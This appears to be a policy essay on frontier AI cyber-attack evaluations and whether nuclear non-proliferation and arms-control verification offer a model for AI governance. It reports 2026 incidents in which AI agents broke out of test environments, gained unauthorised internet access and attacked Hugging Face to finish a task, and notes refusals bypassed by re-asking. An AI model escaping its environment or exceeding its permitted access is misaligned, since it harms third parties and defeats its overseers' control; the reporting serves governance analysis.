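A model with a larger token budget can try more approaches and correct more of its mistakes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens for its shorter tasks. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. An inspector who used only the smaller budget would have recorded a weakness that an attacker could overcome by paying for more tokens.

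A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. AISI uses a simple scaffold for the shorter tasks and says that this understates what models could do with a stronger one. The developer can also change the model between tests without changing its name. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested had the same name as the first.

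Some test conditions make a model look stronger than it would be in practice. The Last Ones has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In Zero Energy, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network to respond to the attack. The evaluators also disabled a Windows protection because it worked badly on the simulated machines. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login credentials.

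Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers the results a conservative estimate, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

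Chance also affects the result when a test consists of only ten attempts. Suppose an agreement forbids the release of any model that can solve The Last Ones at least half the time. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such tests, and its developer could then claim that it was safely below the limit. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and from 26% to 88% for six, so the two Mythos results on this range are not enough to show that the newer version was better. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by running more attempts. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so a hundred would cost less than $10,000.

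A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can do so under those conditions, but a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor tools or stopped too early. Inspectors could therefore show that a model exceeds a limit, but however many tests they ran, they could never be sure that it stays below one. A developer that wanted a low score would have an incentive to test badly. By contrast, one measurement of a uranium sample can show whether it is enriched above or below 20%.

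Any fixed threshold would also soon be out of date. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its shorter tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. AISI does not present this trend as a forecast, but at the February rate the length would grow about 34-fold in the two years that negotiators might spend on a treaty.

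Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading developers, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that current cyber capabilities continue a long-running trend and are not an unexpected jump. Even if the forum is right, a threshold that singled out one model in April 2026 would have applied to several by July. Negotiators would need a procedure for updating the test and a body that both sides trusted to carry it out.

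### Finding a flaw to repair it or to attack it

Even a perfect test could not separate defensive skill from offensive skill, because much of the work is identical. Knowing about the missing check in OpenBSD allows a maintainer to add it or an attacker to crash the machine. If a developer removed the model's ability to find such flaws, maintainers would lose it along with attackers.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more recent example. Irregular, which tests the security risks of AI models, set GPT-6 Astra a series of hacking challenges, during which the model found and exploited several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, including a memory flaw in a popular database system. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the affected parties so they can fix them. A criminal with the same findings could have exploited the flaws before any fix existed.

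Exploits might seem a better place to draw the line, since fixing a flaw requires only knowing about it. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, breaks exploit writing into stages. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model first has to reach the faulty code and reproduce a crash. It then tries to read and change memory freely, control the order in which the program runs its instructions, and finally run any code. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

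An agreement could in principle permit the early stages, which defenders need to confirm that a flaw is real, and restrict the last one. This would hinder defenders less than a ban on finding flaws, but it would still hinder them. A working exploit shows a software maker how serious a flaw is, and companies hire testers to break into their networks with the methods an intruder would use. Testers differ from intruders in having the owner's permission, which no one can determine by examining the model or the exploit.

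Developers may also find it hard to remove only the last stage if, as Anthropic's researchers believe, the skill comes with general coding ability. A developer can instead train a model to refuse certain requests, or filter them on its servers, but these measures limit who can use the skill without removing it from the weights.

Timing largely determines whether a newly found flaw helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker needs one working exploit, while defenders have to write a patch, test it and get everyone to install it. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Rules on access can give defenders a head start, and rules on use can forbid particular attacks. A cap on capability would weaken both sides, so it makes sense only to those who think attackers would gain more from the next model than defenders would.

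### How the capability spreads

A defender's head start lasts only until someone else has a comparable model. Theft is the most complete way to get one, because the thief gains the whole capability at once, without the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but the thief can often remove them easily. Running a frontier model still takes suitable hardware, so theft is most useful to states and well-funded groups.

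In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. A rule about protecting weights would not apply, because the stronger model's weights never leave its developer's servers. A compute threshold might not help either, because the new model can gain some of the benefit of the first model's training without repeating it. The original developer can close suspicious accounts and keep exploits out of the answers by training its model to refuse to write them. It cannot as easily withhold the general coding ability that seems to underlie hacking skill, because ordinary customers pay for that ability.

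The Frontier Model Forum says that distillation by rivals adds to the risk that AI poses to critical infrastructure, but it is hard to establish how much distillation has improved any particular model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. The modest cyber scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are weak evidence for the accusation, though The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that they support it. The joint British and American assessment does not mention distillation, and a model built without distilling from a rival could also write poor exploits.

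Publishing a model's weights spreads it furthest, and no developer can reverse it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind frontier closed models on cyber tasks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

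AISI got these figures by finding an earlier closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release.

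DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. The estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far DeepSeek lags in carrying out long attacks. CAISI (2026) put the same model about eight months behind on tests covering five subjects. AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

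The open-weight models were cheap to run and rarely refused tasks. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model did refuse a task, AISI got around this by asking again.

A later evaluation of Kimi K3 gave no new estimate of the gap in months between models, but the results allow a comparison. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier. This fits the July estimate. Measured by first complete solution, Kimi K3 was only a little over three months behind Mythos Preview, though it succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos three times. The gap was larger on exploits, where Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice. Moonshot AI has since released the model's weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3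 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a British expectation that open-weight models may in 2027 reach the level of skill that the two Astra models showed on Zero Energy. If a developer publishes such a model, rules on access and on the protection of weights will not restrain anyone who downloads it. States could still agree not to use it against one another, but they would have no developer's records to help them identify who had used it.

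## Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a usable model

President John F. Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, and many people credit this largely to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. People who want international rules for AI, including some heads of frontier AI companies, therefore often start from the nuclear example.

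Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both held up the IAEA as an example for AI, Horowitz and Kahn report in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In a September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay on the trouble with such comparisons, nuclear policy researchers Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche write that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that could be made into weapons.

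Altman wants an agency with wide powers of inspection. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed something closer to the treaty itself, under which only states with adequate regulation at home could have powerful AI chips. The case for copying the treaty in this way rests on five premises:

1. Frontier AI depends on a scarce input that inspectors can count. Advanced chips take the place of enriched uranium.
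2. States control the organisations that develop the technology.
3. States without the technology will forgo it in return for benefits.
4. States with the technology fear it enough to accept limits on themselves.
5. The rules can outlast technical change.

If all five premises hold, a few states could control the supply of chips, share the benefits with everyone else and send inspectors to look for cheating. The premises don't have to be completely true, since some were only partly true of nuclear weapons.

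### Chips in the place of enriched uranium

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) concludes that the IAEA's methods would not suit AI. Controlling materials works for nuclear weapons because nobody can build one without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can find tiny traces of them. Afina and Lewis see AI as the reverse case because it is mostly software and has uses throughout society.

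Girish Sastry and colleagues made the best case for the nuclear comparison in 2024. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises their argument that governments can control chips because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. Uranium is similar, since the ore is fairly common and the bottleneck is the plant that enriches it. For chips, the bottlenecks are the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates production of the most advanced ones, and the machines it buys from ASML in the Netherlands.

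The IAEA's significant quantity has a rough equivalent for AI chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 (announced in 2022) achieves in training, then a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 chips running for 90 days. Counting 3,200 chips in a declared building is easier than measuring the plutonium in a plant that extracts it from spent fuel.

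Undeclared chips are the harder problem. The table compares the two inputs.

| | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | Inspectors weigh and measure it, with some error | Inspectors can count separate objects |
| Hidden stock | Leaves radioactive traces | Emits no radiation |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum | Falls as algorithms improve |
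| After use | Each bomb needs its own material | The same chips can train the next model, and anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Remote use | Impossible | Customers can rent chips over the internet |
| Civilian demand | Mainly reactors and research | Most of the economy |

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material, and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A state could account for every chip on its territory and still acquire a dangerous model by downloading its weights.

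Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments can keep chips scarce. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and they expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable chips because export controls give them a commercial reason to try. The controls still limit a country that has to smuggle chips, since it pays more for them, gets fewer, and may struggle to build the largest clusters. But a chip regime would have to tolerate much larger losses than the IAEA, which worries about a few kilograms of missing plutonium.

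### How better algorithms reduce the chips needed

A developer can get more from each chip by changing the structure of the model, choosing better training data or adjusting the training procedure. If such improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every h months, the compute needed after t months is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h)

where C(0) is the compute needed at the start. Estimates of h differ widely. Anson Ho and colleagues, in work with Epoch AI published in 2024, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and put h at about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had calculated in 2020 that the compute needed for a standard level of image recognition had halved every 16 months since 2012.

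The next table applies these rates to the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs 3,200 chips for 90 days at the start.

| Halving time | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 115 |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 400 |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 980 |
| 16 months | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,140 |

After two years, an inspector might therefore be looking for a hidden cluster of about a hundred chips or about a thousand. A government that wanted its threshold to keep covering the same models would have to lower it without knowing by how much. Each reduction would also put more universities and ordinary companies above the threshold.

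These estimates don't reliably indicate hacking skill. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and their data end before developers began training models to reason at length. The gains may also be smaller for groups with few chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the measured improvement came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a group with a hundred chips would benefit less than the table implies, and chip controls would remain more effective.

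Better algorithms also help the leaders, who can use the same improvements on far more chips. Controls can therefore preserve a lead even though they cannot keep any fixed level of capability out of reach. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe export controls as a way to gain time before competitors catch up. On cyber tasks, the leading Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the frontier in July 2026. The NPT was meant to keep non-nuclear states from ever getting the bomb, so a delay of a few months would have been a failure. A delay that short can still help cyber defence if software makers use it to repair flaws.

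### Private companies as developers

Governments designed the first nuclear weapons and still control such weapons tightly. Panda and LaRoche contrast this with AI, which private companies develop for profit and faster than governments can regulate it. The difference matters because states would sign an AI treaty, and a state can only promise what it can make its companies do.

War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the head of a frontier company with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The president has a mandate from voters, Congress can impeach him, and officers may refuse an unlawful order. A chief executive who decides to release a dangerous model answers mainly to investors. AI companies also have a commercial incentive to give as many customers as possible access to their models, while the American armed forces try to keep control of every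 warhead.

Private ownership of AI companies does not necessarily rule out the treaty as a model. Private companies run nuclear power stations in several countries, and the IAEA inspects those stations because the state has accepted safeguards and requires the operators to cooperate. The US government's order on Mythos 5 showed that it can also stop an AI company quickly.

Getting a company to do something it objects to has proved harder. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense after it insisted on restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which courts found unlawful. American negotiators who promised access to a company's models would therefore need a law supporting that promise, or the company could challenge an inspection in court.

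Governments can create state control over AI, but not a physical bottleneck. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that regulating AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. But even a strict domestic law has to work before a model's weights are published, because neither the company nor its government can recall them afterward.

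### Giving up the technology in return for benefits

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons forgo them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar exchange for AI called "Chips for Peace", after President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace plan. According to Hatz, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from states that did not join. Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues have suggested an "NPT+", which would combine limited proliferation of advanced AI with rules on its use and a share of the gains.

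Both plans assume that the nuclear exchange worked because the benefits were attractive. The history that Panda and LaRoche recount is less encouraging:

- South Korea and Taiwan dropped early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Washington offered protection and market access, and threatened to withdraw military support.
- Sweden and Switzerland were put off by the cost.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies and turned towards regional cooperation.
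- Libya gave up its programme after long American and British pressure, and Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria.
- India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to build the bomb anyway.

Reactors and technical help are not the decisive reason anywhere in this list. They may have made the treaty easier to sell at home, but states accepted it in large part because of security guarantees, threats and cost. A promise of AI benefits would probably need similar support, and no state currently guarantees the security of another's computer networks as the United States guarantees South Korea's territory.

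AI is also harder to give up than nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of a nuclear weapon is binary, because even an old and crude one transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A country that renounces nuclear weapons can keep its nuclear power stations, but one that renounces frontier models loses some of their usefulness in almost every industry, as well as the best tool for finding flaws in its own software. Access to a foreign company's model would be a partial substitute, but the Mythos 5 order showed how suddenly a government can end such access.

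States might also see the arrangement as unfair. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed after the Second World War, would have given an international organisation control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to cement American dominance. China could make the same objection to an agreement that froze the current distribution of chips.

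Experts disagree about whether a restricted club could work. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which lasts only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) calls traditional arms control unsuitable for AI that would match people across most tasks, yet it suggests an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications. On the evidence about chips, a member that left such a cartel could lose a lot in the near term, but it would lose less as substitutes improved.

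### Whether the leading states fear AI enough

The United States and China would have to limit themselves, or at least admit inspectors, but so far they have mostly treated AI as a race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes how the American position hardened. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later, the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule two days before it was due to take effect. The rule, which somewhat resembled Belfield's proposal, would have sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, and the department said it would stifle American innovation. China responded in July 2025 by proposing a world organisation for AI cooperation, in which a country that is behind would give up less than the leader.

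Game theory helps explain why fear matters here. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the race with two games from Cold War strategy. One is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each rival can race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3. If one races alone, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both race, each scores 2. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

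Now suppose that a race between the two ends in a disaster worth 0 to each. A state that expects its rival to race does better to hold back, because it gets 1 instead of 0. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Both sides fear the disaster and so have a reason to avoid it, though each would still prefer the other to hold back. Donald Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI wins" fits the first game. Kluth thinks the second is closer to the truth, and he doubts that AI will stop changing for long enough to let rivals reach the kind of stability that the Cold War eventually produced.

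In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, which gave both governments some reason to think about shared disasters. In the best-known case, in July, a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to War on the Rocks, the agents were looking for information to help them complete their assigned task.

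Panda and LaRoche report that these incidents alarmed Washington, but doubt that the incidents can sustain the political pressure a lasting system of oversight needs. They have not caused widespread damage, they are remote from most people's lives, and their significance is disputed, whereas nobody could dispute what had happened at Hiroshima.

Hiroshima alone did not produce the NPT. The bombing led governments to seriously discuss international control of atomic energy for a few years, but the Baruch Plan to establish it failed. The treaty opened for signature 23 years after the bombing. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute its success to the superpowers' later vulnerability to each other and their shared interest in stopping anyone else from getting the bomb. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had made that vulnerability very clear to the two leaders, and within a year they had a hotline and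 a partial ban on nuclear tests.

The incidents of 2026 fall short by the standard of that history, and not only because there were no casualties. An American company's agents attacked another company, so Chinese leaders could see an American failure, and American leaders could see a problem for the company's engineers. Neither government had to back down in front of the other. But the incidents did show that a developer can cause harm abroad without anyone intending it, which gives each government a reason to care about safety in the other's laboratories, even if it thinks it is winning.

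The response to the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 may be a closer nuclear precedent. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months later, while arms control continued separately. The incidents of 2026 might similarly support a duty to warn other states when an AI system escapes control. Such a duty would be useful, but it would fall far short of limiting what the leading states may build.

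More frightening events could still come, but harm from AI-enabled hacking might instead build up through many intrusions, with no single day that forces leaders to act. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security centre CISAC, cautions against imagining AI danger as a sudden nuclear attack, since this can bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Afina and Lewis said in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic or existential risk from AI. The cyber tests of 2026 provide good evidence of a lesser risk, a serious danger to networks. That may be enough for rules on particular attacks or on warning other states, but it is a weak basis for expecting either power to give up its lead.

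### Keeping the rules up to date

The IAEA can still use its "significant quantities" from the 1970s because the physics of plutonium has not changed. AI researchers have no similar constant. One objection to an "IAEA for AI" that Hatz collects is that the technology develops faster than institutions can respond.

The NPT is a partly usable model because its text lists no equipment and specifies no quantities of material. Exporting countries and the IAEA settled those details separately and revised them without amending the treaty. An AI agreement could likewise state a general duty and let a technical body set the compute threshold or the cyber test.

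The nuclear timetable would be far too slow for AI. The IAEA took six years to get from the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to the Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 500 in that time. Afina and Lewis prefer the International Telecommunication Union as a model. Its members revise the rules on radio frequencies at conferences held every three or four years. At the same rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of roughly 20 to 60 between conferences. A technical body for AI would have to act within months, and its members would have to accept new limits without ratifying each one. States rarely give an outside body that much authority over national security.

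Nuclear rules have failed more because of political breakdown than technical change. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that people began to look to arms control for lessons on AI just as several arms control treaties were collapsing. New START has since expired, although the two sides still knew how to count missiles. An AI agreement would have to survive similar political breakdown while its technical basis kept changing.

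The NPT survived even though China and France, two of the five nuclear powers it recognises, joined only in 1992. An AI agreement could hardly work if either of the two countries that build frontier models stayed out for that long.

### Copying the treaty or borrowing its methods

Much of the disagreement about the nuclear analogy comes from people using it for different purposes. To examine this, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that linked AI with nuclear technology or its control. She screened titles, abstracts and introductions, followed up references, and kept 43 works that focus on AI risk or governance and explicitly draw lessons from the nuclear record. These works deal with the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation.

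Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Some authors borrow nuclear concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any state from seeking dominance. Others use nuclear history as a warning, as Boudreaux and colleagues do with the Baruch Plan, or to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits.

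Hatz's method somewhat favours this conclusion. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, and works that make no recommendation for AI. Critics who think the nuclear record is irrelevant have little reason to study a case in detail, so their work was less likely to be among the 43 she reviewed. The review is good evidence that researchers can learn something from nuclear history, but it cannot establish whether a treaty modelled on the NPT would work.

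The premises that matter depend on the use.

| Use of the nuclear example | Countable, scarce input | State control of developers | Others forgo the technology | Leaders accept limits | Rules that last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty that decides which states may have frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An inspection agency with the same rules for every member | Something to measure, scarce or not | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with frequent revision |
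| Particular methods, such as counting or notification, in an agreement between rivals | Only for counting | For the activity in question | No | On that activity | For the life of the agreement |
| History as a source of concepts and warnings | No | No | No | No | No |

A full copy of the treaty fails this test. Chips are scarce enough to slow a competitor, and governments could pass laws to control their companies, but there is little sign that other states would forgo frontier AI or that the two leading states would accept limits. An agency of the kind Altman describes avoids dividing states into two classes, but both leading states would still have to let it in.

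Horowitz and Kahn would abandon the nuclear model. They prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and argue that pursuing an IAEA for AI takes time away from more practical work. Standards bodies suit problems in which everyone gains from following the same rule, as airlines do when they fly between countries. They could help states agree on how to test models or report flaws. They are less suited to cases where a state gains from secretly keeping an exploit, a problem arms control negotiators know well.

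Borrowing individual methods requires much less agreement. In 2023, Mauricio Baker concluded from the nuclear record that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become about as difficult as it was for past nuclear treaties, if governments focused on chips and developed the techniques early. Panda and McKeon also advise starting the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts.

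Countries have measured weapons tests together before agreeing on how to verify a treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions at test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on how to check it. American and Chinese specialists could start similarly by running the same open-weight model on the same simulated network and comparing their scores. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and they would learn how far their measurements differed before negotiating a treaty limit.

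## Why rivals seldom accept inspection

Joint tests on an open-weight model would reveal little, but a treaty limit would also have to cover models that a company or an army keeps secret. Inspectors who check secret models may also learn other things. Governments have faced this problem with many kinds of weapons. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. Some provide for extensive inspection, while others rely on each party's own reports.

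### A minimum and a maximum level of access

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman find that fear of cheating only partly explains why rivals seldom agree to limit arms. A state that wants to prove it is not arming can let its rival inspect it, and an agreement would save both sides money. They therefore ask why states refuse inspection.

They argue that inspection must reveal enough for a rival to notice cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better to attack, or to arm itself with what it has learned, than to keep the agreement. If detecting cheating requires more access than is safe to give, no agreement can work.

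Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 10 to each of two rivals. The inspection needed to reassure them exposes secrets, and each side loses 12 as a result, even after counting what it learns about the other. Each would be 2 worse off with the agreement, so they make no deal. Halving the number of inspections wouldn't help if neither side then trusted the result. But a method that gave the same assurance with half the exposure would reduce the loss to 6, leaving each side with a gain of 4.

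In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, state B can arm in secret and state A can respond by attacking or by arming too. (Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both can arm.) In each round, B can invest in new weapons at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then sees the result. If it fails, A still notices the attempt with probability τ, which rises with the access that B allows. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later rounds, B has no reason to cheat secretly if

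[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where S is the total that the agreement saves the two sides, and G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left side is the most that B could lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light. The right side is what B can expect to gain.

With S = 20, G = 60, k = 2 and a 20% chance of success per round, A must be able to notice a failed attempt at least 37.5% of the time. If the chance of success is 30%, the minimum rises to about 71%. A capability that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer inspection, which is discouraging for the inspection of AI models whose cyber skills improve within months.

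The temptation to cheat does not prevent an agreement by itself, though. If inspection exposed nothing of military value, B could allow more of it until A was certain to notice any cheating, and an agreement would always be possible. The two sides also don't need inspectors if A's spies and satellites already provide the minimum information an agreement requires.

### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

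The paper's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it was also helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. Inspectors had good reason to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

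On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its obstruction of the inspectors as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. The naval treaties of Washington and London therefore needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspection. Britain refused inspection because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had seen what the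 First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty negotiations show that a better inspection method can save an agreement. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at home on those terms. Negotiators later settled for narrower access and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

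These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other obstacles were present too, so this figure doesn't show that the fear of exposure caused all of that spending. The cabinet papers and tapes are stronger evidence because they record the motive directly.

Other explanations point to obstacles that arise before inspection becomes an issue. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, rejects the assumption that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and expresses doubt that they are today. Coe and Vaynman's theory covers rivals who would both gain from a deal, so it does little to explain the behavior of a state that expects to win the race. Nobody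 has records like the Iraqi tapes that would show which obstacle matters more for the United States and China.

Vaynman's later work suggests that the political obstacle can change when upheaval inside a rival state makes its intentions hard to read. A state that had assumed the worst may then think a deal is worth trying, but only with close inspection. She points to 1987, when Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

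### Missile silos and fermenters

Some technologies make the trade-off between transparency and security much harsher than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, states will accept less access, because inspectors will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

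Missile silos are easier to inspect than biotechnology facilities. A hardened silo at a remote military site looks nothing like a civilian launch pad, and long-range rockets have only a few uses. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspectors who enter the building around it may see many of a company's trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies in this way. The table gives five of their cases and adds AI data centres.

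| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from 1970 | Easily | Low | Limits checked by satellite, later also by inspectors |
| Nuclear fuel production | With difficulty | Low | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspectors |
| Warships | Easily | High | Naval treaties without inspectors |
| Biotechnology, since 1953 | With difficulty | High | A ban without inspectors |
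| Cyber weapons | With difficulty | High | No arms control agreement |
| AI data centres | The building easily, the calculation with difficulty | High | No agreement yet |

Many countries let the IAEA in partly because a visit to a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but inspections could also reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

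Vaynman and Coe attributed the missile agreements of the 1970s to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had changed. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart, mainly because the Soviet Union had begun to build and base them differently. The two explanations are compatible, since American satellites still had to photograph the silos. But the second suggests that states can make a technology easier to verify by changing how they deploy it, for example by keeping military computing in separate buildings.

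### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. It forbids biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification and does not list forbidden equipment, so a violation depends largely on intent. A laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines has a lawful reason to keep live anthrax. An inspector who found it there would not know whether the state was cheating, but might have learned how a company makes its product.

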